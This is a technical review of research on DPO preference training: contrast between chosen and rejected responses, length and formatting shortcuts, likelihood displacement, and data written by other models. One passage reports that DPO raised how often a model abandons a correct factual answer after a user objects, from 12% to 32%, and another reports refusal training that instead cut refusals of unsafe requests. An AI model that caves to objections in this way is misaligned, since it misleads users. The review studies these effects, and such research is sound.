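Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average gap in quality grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, but wider gaps gave no further improvement. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were roughly as good as those of the model being trained. Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. They suspect that this training suppressed good behaviour, since the rejected responses were far better than anything Tülu would write. This fits Kim and colleagues' result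 on good responses that are repeatedly rejected in favour of better ones.

Geng and colleagues proved for logistic regression that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. In this setting, a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. If one teacher is more accurate than the other, this difference points partly toward the true direction, even when both teachers are poor. The teachers' remaining errors hurt the student only if they align with its own, which random errors rarely do in a high-dimensional space. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten random pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy improve a student with 80% accuracy.

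### How Olmo 3 built its preference data

The Olmo 3 developers relied heavily on this idea. For the reasoning model, they used 200,000 prompts and had the two Qwen3 models write the responses, partly because few open reasoning models were available for a more varied pool. Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2 on benchmarks, well above the model being trained, but SFT on its responses still made that model worse. The developers guess that their model had already learned from better examples during its earlier SFT.

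For the ordinary chat model, the developers also wanted judged pairs, and they began by updating an older pipeline. They replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the responses. The new data were no better than the old, and in some attempts worse. The developers concluded that the models writing the responses were all too good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected responses. They then included responses from weak models in every set of candidates and used the worst candidate as the rejected response. The resulting pairs were clearly better than the old ones. A mix of judged pairs and big-over-small pairs worked better than either kind alone.

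Performance on each type of task peaked at a different number of pairs and then declined as more were added, so the developers tuned the size of the dataset.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that a model learns nothing from pairs without contrast, and that extra contrast stops helping at some point. Most of Pan and colleagues' experiments were probably past that point. In their UltraFeedback datasets, the smallest average gap was 1.34 on the reward model's scale. If we read the scores as Bradley–Terry rewards, a judge would prefer the chosen response 79% of the time at that gap, which is close to the 80.5% agreement for the Qwen pairs that worked well for Geng and colleagues.

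The quality of the chosen responses explains some of the rest. Many UltraFeedback responses come from models of 2023 or earlier, so the lower tiers in Pan and colleagues' experiments were probably worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT could already write. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen quality matters below that level. With chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model than Tülu, they got an average of only 59.3.

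Studies disagree about whether better responses still help above that level. Pan and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising with response quality, up to the best responses. Geng and colleagues got 36.1 on the same benchmark with the 3B model's responses and 32.8 with the official Tülu data, although GPT-4o had rated the official chosen responses higher, at 4.44 against 3.98 out of 5. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. Pan and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments, but they used a single reward model to define quality in all of them, and that model may score responses much as the AlpacaEval judge does.

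### Length and other shortcuts

The ratio C/R applies to every feature of a response, including irrelevant ones. If 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones have bold headings, the formula multiplies the odds of headings by 2.25, just as it did for right answers. Geng and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average number of bold headings per response rose from 5.9 to 81, and nearly every word became a heading.

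Length is the most common shortcut, because AI judges tend to prefer longer answers and larger models tend to write them. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) measured length in pairs from several sources.

| Source of the pairs | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
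| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

The DPO loss amplifies the preference for longer responses in the data. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so an average rise of 0.01 per token gives a log-ratio of 1 for a response of 100 tokens and 5 for one of 500. When the chosen response is the longer one, a small change per token is therefore enough to widen the margin. Length-normalised DPO removes this advantage by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, but longer responses are still preferred in the data.

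The Olmo 3 developers instead filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of their dataset, keeping only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The model's answers became much shorter. Its scores fell on competition maths, where longer working helps, but in informal tests the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers. The model trained on the filtered data also performed better after reinforcement learning. The developers think this was because shorter reasoning fits better into a limited context window.

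Models can still learn other shortcuts when length is controlled. Curci and colleagues, using length-normalised DPO throughout, took the prompts of an existing dataset, whose responses came from many models and an AI judge, and had one large and one small model rewrite all the responses. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the rewritten data lowered it by 0.1 on average across the model pairs tested. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with the rewritten data. Yet during training they learned to tell chosen from rejected responses more accurately on that data, which suggests that they had found an easier cue than quality. On maths problems, a simple classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, could perfectly distinguish the responses of the two models in one pair.

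This is hard to reconcile with the success of Geng and colleagues and of Olmo 3, which used one of the same model pairs. Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller or older models, and they did not directly test whether removing the formatting differences would restore the gains. They also tried mixing responses from nine models, ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge. This improved the average over single pairs for three of four models, and in the best case the gain rose from 0.8 points to 2.0. The judged data still performed much better.

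Some shortcuts can't be seen in the individual pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a correct factual answer after an objection. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. The preference data contained no examples of a model giving in, and only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote many of the chosen responses, gives in over 20 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on pairs with a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B raised the rate to 35%, while training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

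Removing suspicious examples barely helped, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset. The behaviour of the models that wrote the responses was a better guide. Across 15 pairs of these models, the ratio of their rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate, so developers can test both models before generating any data. Six other losses that contrast chosen with rejected responses had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses had less than half the effect of DPO.

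For DPO, the quality of the comparison between chosen and rejected responses therefore matters more than the quality of the responses themselves. Chosen responses at about the model's own level are often good enough, and better ones mainly help with chat. But a developer has to know how the chosen and rejected responses differ as groups, which reading individual pairs may not reveal.

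## Why can training make the preferred response less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −12, and training moves them to −14 and −30. The log-ratios are then −4 and −18. With β = 0.1 the margin has risen from 0 to 1.4, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. Yet the model is now about 55 times less likely to write the chosen response, and about 66 million times less likely to write the rejected one.

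Researchers noticed this effect, called likelihood displacement, soon after DPO appeared. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2024) cites a training run that Eric Mitchell published in 2023, in which preferred and rejected responses both became less likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must gain the probability that these lose. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

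### When a fall is harmless

Some chosen responses should become less likely. At DPO's ideal optimum, a response gains probability only if its factor e^(r/β), where r is its reward, is above the average for the reference model's responses. When β is small, the highest-reward responses dominate that average, so a chosen response can fall below it even if its reward is higher than the rejected response's.

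If three responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then with β = 0.1 the best one ends up with nearly all the probability. The middle one becomes about 7,300 times less likely than it was, even though it is the chosen response in any comparison with the worst. The same reasoning applies when a model learns from two responses that are both weaker than its own, as in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. A good outcome in that case is for both responses to become less likely.

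Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also make a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability unavoidable. If developers first train on these responses until the reference model reproduces their distribution, their average log-ratio is −KL(π₀ ‖ π). This is never positive, so any change in the policy's distribution lowers the average log-probability. According to Razin and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up paper by Rafailov and co-authors attributed displacement to SFT. But SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped it.

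Finally, the log-probability of a long response measures how likely the model is to produce that exact wording. If a change of style lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.1, a 300-token response becomes about ten trillion times less likely, though the model may still give the same answer in other words.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues looked for harmful displacement in the simplest setting they could find. The model read a statement and answered in one word whether it was something the model would say. After brief SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this for up to ten prompts with each of three models.

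Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains were in harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Across all the runs, the probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. Each model trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, so neither a large dataset nor a lack of capacity can explain the result.

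The figures give the largest fall between any two training steps, which often came after a steep rise. In four of the six settings that Razin and colleagues tabulate, the chosen word was still more likely after 100 steps than before DPO began. The shift to "Yes" was also temporary. After five steps "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average in OLMo-1B, but by step 100 the largest gains belonged to "no" and "No" with a space in front. In Gemma-2B, words of agreement were among the top three gainers in only a few runs. The experiment shows that probability can move to the opposite answer during training, but not that it usually remains there when training ends.

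*ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, reports a similarly ambiguous result. Under DPO, the average implicit reward of chosen responses rose, then declined to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. The paper treats the decline as likelihood displacement, but on the usual definition, a positive implicit reward means that the chosen response is still more likely than under the reference model.

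### Why similar responses fall together

Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g₋ the same for the rejected response. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋. The chosen response's log-probability then changes in proportion to

g₊ · g₊ − g₊ · g₋

The first term, g₊ · g₊, is the direct effect of pushing the chosen response up. The second, g₊ · g₋, is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it lowers the chosen response's probability when the two gradients point in similar directions. The chosen response becomes less likely overall if g₊ · g₋ is greater than g₊ · g₊. For this to happen, the rejected response's gradient must point in a similar direction to the chosen response's and also be longer.

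The two gradients often point in similar directions. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *DPO-Shift* that g₊ · g₋ was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a Llama 3 8B model. In one of their examples from the dataset, both responses state that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist.

To explain why an opposite answer can gain probability, Razin and colleagues looked at how a model picks its next token. The model summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, the token unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of these two vectors, and a higher score means a higher probability. A DPO step on a one-word pair moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the two words' unembeddings.

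Suppose each word is represented by a vector of two invented numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how mild it is. The preferred response, "No", is (2, 1), the rejected response, "Never", is (3, 0), and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Moving the hidden embedding by the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (−1, 1), changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more. This happens because "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves toward "Yes".

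Training also adjusts the token vectors, which always pushes the chosen word's probability up. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, the chosen word in a single one-word pair can't become less likely. Kim and colleagues' analysis, which treats every response separately, similarly implies that a response that wins all its comparisons can only become more likely. When training does make such a response less likely, the drop comes from the parts of the model that responses share.

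### A score for risky pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let S(A) be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of response A. Then

CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)

The CHES formula has the same form as the condition on gradients, but with the sign reversed, so a higher score means a greater risk of displacement. The exact expression gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient, and CHES approximates it by setting every coefficient to 1. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested.

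"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tested the CHES score by ranking the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, taking groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and running DPO on each group separately. Chosen responses became less likely in the groups with high CHES scores, with larger drops at higher scores, and more likely in the groups with low scores. Two simpler measures failed to predict these drops: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and a comparison of only the responses' final hidden embeddings.

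Part of this success may be due to length. Almost all hidden embeddings in these models have positive dot products with each other, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response did tend to be the longer one. Filtering by the raw score would therefore favour pairs with long chosen responses, and Razin and colleagues filtered by a length-normalised version instead.

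### Training to refuse, with the opposite result

"Unintentional Unalignment" reports an experiment that tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to each of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. If only one of the two was a refusal, it was the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

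DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training. None of the data was meant to make the models more helpful, so the drop wasn't the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Making the rejected refusal less likely also made the chosen one less likely, and compliant answers became more likely. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates dropped about as far as with the full dataset.

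They then compared three ways to prevent this. One added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards making the chosen response more likely. Another kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third used a different dataset of responses from various models, in which human raters had labelled one response in each pair as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal. The log-probability columns give the average change for chosen responses in each training set.

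| Training | Gemma, change in log-probability | Llama, change in log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The filtered data worked better than the SFT term, even though the chosen refusals still became much less likely. Presumably their probability went to other refusals. A developer who watched only the log-probability of chosen responses would have wrongly judged the SFT term to be the better remedy.

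Two features of the set-up limit how far the result generalises. For DPO on the models' own pairs, Razin and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher than in their other DPO experiments, because they chose the highest rate at which the loss still fell. The training set also had only about 370 pairs, of which the filter kept around 18. They don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common. They note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

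Lowering the probability of preferred responses probably does more harm in maths, since few responses to a problem are correct and the lost probability can easily go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on maths and reasoning. However, DPO slightly improved GSM8K scores in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

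### When the rejected response is almost gone

Yan and colleagues offer a different account, based on what happens late in training. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the slope for the rejected response is steeper by a factor of the chosen probability divided by the rejected one. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the slope is 100 times steeper. They argue that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, DPO only suppresses that response and can no longer make the chosen one more likely.

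Much of this imbalance comes from measuring the slopes with respect to probabilities rather than log-probabilities. The DPO gradient formula shows that the slopes with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are always equal in size. A very steep slope with respect to a tiny probability need not mean a large change in the model's parameters. Explaining why the chosen response becomes less likely therefore still requires some link between the two responses, and Yan and colleagues themselves point to the tokens and patterns the responses share.

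Yan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and later fell, while that of the two unseen responses rose. The network trained for 500 passes over the data, whereas DPO on a language model typically uses one. They acknowledge that the toy model exaggerates the effect.

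In language models, the harm depended on the pairs and on the model. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models on maths problems and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Training the 13B model on pairs it had written itself raised the share of answers with full marks from 32.2% to 37.1%, and the rejected responses lost probability more slowly than in the other set-ups. When both responses came from other sources, the share fell to 26.8%. The 33B model improved from 44.5% to 47.5% in the first case and to 46.6% in the second.

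### Remedies in the loss

The simplest remedy is the SFT term, which adds −λ × log π(chosen) to the loss, where λ sets its strength. This term always pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of length-normalised DPO with such a term, found that it largely suppressed the decline in the likelihood of chosen responses. However, the term also trains the model to imitate those responses. This is useful when they are better than the model's own, but SFT on weaker responses made models worse in every test in the previous section.

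DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper *Smaug*, acts only when a chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start. As Razin and colleagues describe it, the method then gives extra weight to the chosen response's log-probability:

margin = β × [(1 + λ) × log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected)]

In the example with log-ratios of −4 and −18, setting λ = 5 would change the margin from 1.4 to −0.6. The loss would be 1.04, worse than the 0.69 at the start, so training could no longer reduce the loss this way. The penalty also applies when a fall in likelihood is harmless or desirable, as with the middle response of the three above. Pal and colleagues attributed the fall in the preferred response's likelihood to pairs that differ by only a few edits, and showed the effect in controlled settings.

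DPO-Shift weakens the push on the rejected response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor f below 1. Yang and colleagues proved that, compared with a DPO step, this changes the chosen response's log-probability by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × g₊ · g₋, averaged over the weighted pairs. Chosen responses therefore benefit when the two responses in most pairs are similar, but the model usually becomes worse at ranking chosen above rejected. Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, makes much the same change by giving the rejected response a smaller beta. On a poetry task with β = 0.1 for chosen responses, lowering the beta for rejected responses below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement, and Yan and colleagues warn that the method then starts to behave like SFT.

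The benefits of DPO-Shift were small. Yang and colleagues tried ten fixed values of f and six schedules that varied f during training. They scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that an AI judge rates out of 10.

| Setting | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
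| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, best of 16 settings | 6.74 | 7.04 |

With f = 0.95, DPO-Shift gave chosen responses in the test set a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO, so DPO gave each token, on average, about a quarter of the probability that DPO-Shift did. But DPO-Shift's MT-Bench score at this setting was slightly lower than DPO's for Llama and the same for Qwen. DPO-Shift beat DPO in a separate comparison, but there the answers were judged partly on how close they were to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely.

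*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) proved that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty includes only the responses in the dataset. In a KL divergence, a response whose probability changes by a factor t contributes its reference probability times t × log t, which is negative when t is between 0 and 1 and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The total over all responses can't be negative, but a total over only some of them can. If a response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimum of this objective leaves the responses in the dataset with at most 37% of their reference probability.

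SquaredPO replaces the t × log t in DPO with (log t)²/2, where t is a response's current probability divided by its original probability. The new function is lowest at t = 1, where the probability has not changed. The resulting loss divides beta by t separately for each response. If the chosen response stays put and the rejected one becomes ten times less likely, the margin at β = 0.1 is 2.3, compared with 0.23 under DPO, so the pair loses most of its weight much sooner. The chosen response adds most to the margin at about 2.7 times its original probability and less beyond that, which limits gains. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

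The method in *ACPO* treats the chosen and rejected responses asymmetrically. It reached nearly the same final margin as DPO while keeping chosen responses more likely, and DPO-Shift achieved only about half of ACPO's gain in the chosen reward. Keeping chosen responses likely therefore need not reduce the margin much, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

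## What happens when the pairs come from another model?

A dataset can fail to match the model being trained for two reasons. The first is source mismatch, which exists before training starts because a person or another model wrote responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The second is drift. Even if the reference model wrote every pair, the policy changes with each training step and begins to produce responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

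DPO can move a model far from its reference model. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and measured a KL divergence of 45 from the reference model. Since this divergence is an average log-ratio, a typical summary from the trained model was more than ten billion billion times likelier under that model than under the reference model. Much of this difference may be in wording, since a rise of 0.85 in log-probability per token adds up to 45 over 53 tokens, the longest summary they allowed. Even so, the reference model would practically never produce the exact text that the trained model writes.

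### What the loss leaves open

Song and colleagues measure how well the training responses cover the responses the policy could produce. They assume that the reference model writes the pairs, and say that it has global coverage with constant C if no possible policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability. One possible policy always gives the reference model's rarest response, so C is at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. C is finite because a language model gives every text some probability, but it is extremely large.

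Kim and colleagues proved that the DPO loss doesn't determine the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, which are most of the possible responses. For example, multiplying the probability of every response in the dataset by 0.1 lowers every log-ratio by 2.3, so the margins and the loss stay the same. The freed probability can go to any responses outside the dataset.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses and one preference pair.

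| | Chosen | Rejected | Never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss is lowest whenever the rejected response has zero probability, no matter how the other two responses split the rest. PPO can't produce the policy in the middle row, because the best policy under RLHF multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so any response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

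The example unrealistically assumes a certain label and a reference probability of exactly zero. DPO has the same problem when the label is uncertain. If 60% of judges prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, the loss fixes the odds between the chosen and rejected responses at about 58 to 1. Probabilities of 0.0983 and 0.0017 meet those odds but leave 0.9 for the third response.

PPO's absolute protection depends on the reference model giving the third response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, the DPO loss still allows a probability of 0.9 on the third response, and PPO no longer rules it out. With β = 0.1, PPO would put nine times as much probability on the third response as on the chosen one if its reward model scored the third response 0.77 higher. The reward model was not trained on any comparison with that response either,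 so its score depends on how well it generalises.

Training may also fail to reach a policy that the loss allows. In a model that stores a separate score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, each DPO step raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the third response's score unchanged. If the chosen and rejected responses start equally likely, the third can only lose probability.

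The result changes if the chosen response starts out rare, as it may when a different model wrote it. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.01 for the chosen response, 0.90 for the rejected one and 0.09 for the third. At first, the chosen response gains less probability than the rejected one loses, so the third response climbs to 0.32. With β = 0.1, it returns to 0.09 only when the margin reaches 0.9, and training could easily stop before then.

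Real models also share parameters between responses, which can help or hurt. Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network on a task with eight prompts and eight responses, and found that DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the dataset, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Song and colleagues simulated a case in which shared features between responses helped. They described 100 responses by 16 features and drew all the pairs from 50 of those responses, leaving out the best one. DPO still made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common, and the average probability of unseen responses rose even though the data contained no information about their quality.

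### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues objected that Xu's example requires arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. In their version, the implicit reward of each covered response is too low by only a small amount d. Each covered response then has e^(−d/β) times its ideal probability, and the remaining probability goes to a response that the reference model never gives. With β = 0.1, that response gets 9.5% of the probability when d is 0.01 and 63% when d is 0.1.

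Because the reference probability is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. If the reference probability were one in a billion instead, the 9.5% leak would incur a KL penalty of about 0.17. The harm would then depend on how bad the leaked response is.

If RLHF's reward model gives only scores between −R and R, the optimal policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. The reference model scores at least −R on average and has a KL penalty of zero. The optimal policy scores at most R, so its penalty can't exceed 2R and its KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. RLHF therefore needs the data to cover only policies within that distance. DPO's implicit reward isn't bounded, so this guarantee doesn't extend to DPO.

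Song and colleagues proved that, for both methods, the shortfall from the ideal policy is at most proportional to C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. For DPO, C is the global constant. For RLHF, C is the constant for policies within the KL limit. This constant is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller.

The limit can be loose in practice. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, it is 100, more than twice the divergence of 45 that Song and colleagues measured for DPO. They also note that a policy within the limit can make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference model does.

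The practical test was HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO. It estimates the penalty from responses that the policy generates during training, which need no preference labels.

| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate on Reddit summaries | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate on Reddit summaries | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
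| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The Llama model scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before any of this training, so HyPO mostly kept that score from falling. On the summaries, HyPO still did worse than published PPO results. DPO's lack of a penalty on the policy's own responses seems to explain only part of its disadvantage.

### Safety and programming experiments

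Xu and colleagues studied source mismatch in a real model, Llama-2-7B, after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then ran DPO on SafeRLHF, whose pairs are labeled separately for helpfulness and safety. The chosen response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They scored outputs with the evaluation models released with SafeRLHF, measuring helpfulness relative to a model called Beaver.

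| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on self-generated pairs, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on self-generated pairs, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
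| DPO on self-generated pairs, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The simplest remedy for source mismatch is to run SFT on the preference data before DPO, which makes the reference model more likely to write such responses. Running SFT on the safe responses first raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Some of that gain came from the SFT itself. Xu and colleagues list an SFT version of Llama-2-7B with a safety rate of 52.1% in their main benchmark. If this is the same model, SFT contributed about 10 points, and DPO then added 20, compared with the 14 it added to the Alpaca model. SFT also doesn't reduce drift, and it can make a model worse if the responses are weaker than its own.

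The filtering results depend more on what the pairs contain than on their source. A pair of two unsafe responses teaches the model to prefer one unsafe answer to another, and removing such pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues labelled only the pairs of two safe responses by helpfulness. Without these pairs, the model became safer, but its helpfulness dropped by 5.3 points.

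For the self-generated pairs, the model trained with SFT on safe responses wrote new answers, and a learned reward model labelled them. The model from each round became the reference model for the next. One round gave a safety rate 15 points higher than DPO on the unfiltered fixed pairs did. Some of that gain may not come from the better match between the pairs and the model, because the labels changed along with the answers. Later rounds matched PPO on safety but were still far less helpful.

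On HH-RLHF, the dataset of human comparisons, training DPO on self-generated pairs closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO, as measured by a separate reward model. When GPT-4 compared answers from PPO and ordinary DPO, it preferred PPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. With self-generated pairs for DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 36% and DPO's in 28%.

DPO failed completely on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Code Llama 34B could write 1,000 programs per problem, check them on public tests and submit ten. It solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code. After iterative DPO, it solved 3.2%.

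Source mismatch may have caused much of that collapse, but results on APPS, an easier programming dataset, suggest other causes as well. Xu and colleagues had the model write five programs per problem and labelled them with test cases, which identify correct programs almost perfectly. DPO still lowered the 34B model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. The pairs were not fully on-policy, because Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response when all five programs failed. PPO wasn't reliable on code either, and its baseline version solved only 18.0% of these problems. Normalising the advantages, which estimate how much better a response is than expected, raised this to 38.1%, and PPO overtook SFT once Xu and colleagues also increased the batch size.

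### Why fresh responses help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, separated the source of the responses from other differences between methods. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the pairs in four datasets in place of human judges. In the offline runs, smaller models were trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a second preference model was trained on the same pairs, then labelled new responses that the policy generated during training. The main runs used IPO, a method related to DPO that uses a squared loss.

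At the same KL divergence, the online models generally had higher win rates against a fixed baseline, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so more tuning can't explain the online advantage.

Researchers tested whether online runs did better because their data covered more responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them, so both models saw the same responses and labels in a different order. On most of the datasets, the new model did little better than one trained on the original offline pairs. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm. A wide range of responses therefore isn't enough, and the model also has to train on each pair when it is likely to write something similar.

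Training on pairs written entirely by the final online model improved the SFT model only slightly, even though those responses were much better than the SFT model's own. Pairs in which the SFT model had written at least one response worked better. The original pairs were also hard to improve on, presumably because the SFT model had already been trained on both responses from every pair, so the source mismatch was small.

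One exception was a dataset of chatbot conversations, where the shuffled pairs came close to the online result. The shuffled pairs also became more competitive on two of three tasks as Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Their models are small by current standards. Geng and colleagues later got good results from pairs written entirely by other models, so source mismatch doesn't always prevent learning.

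Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that when on-policy data matter depends partly on where the best responses lie. They built artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on response length, and varied how many times they updated the policy before sampling new responses from it.

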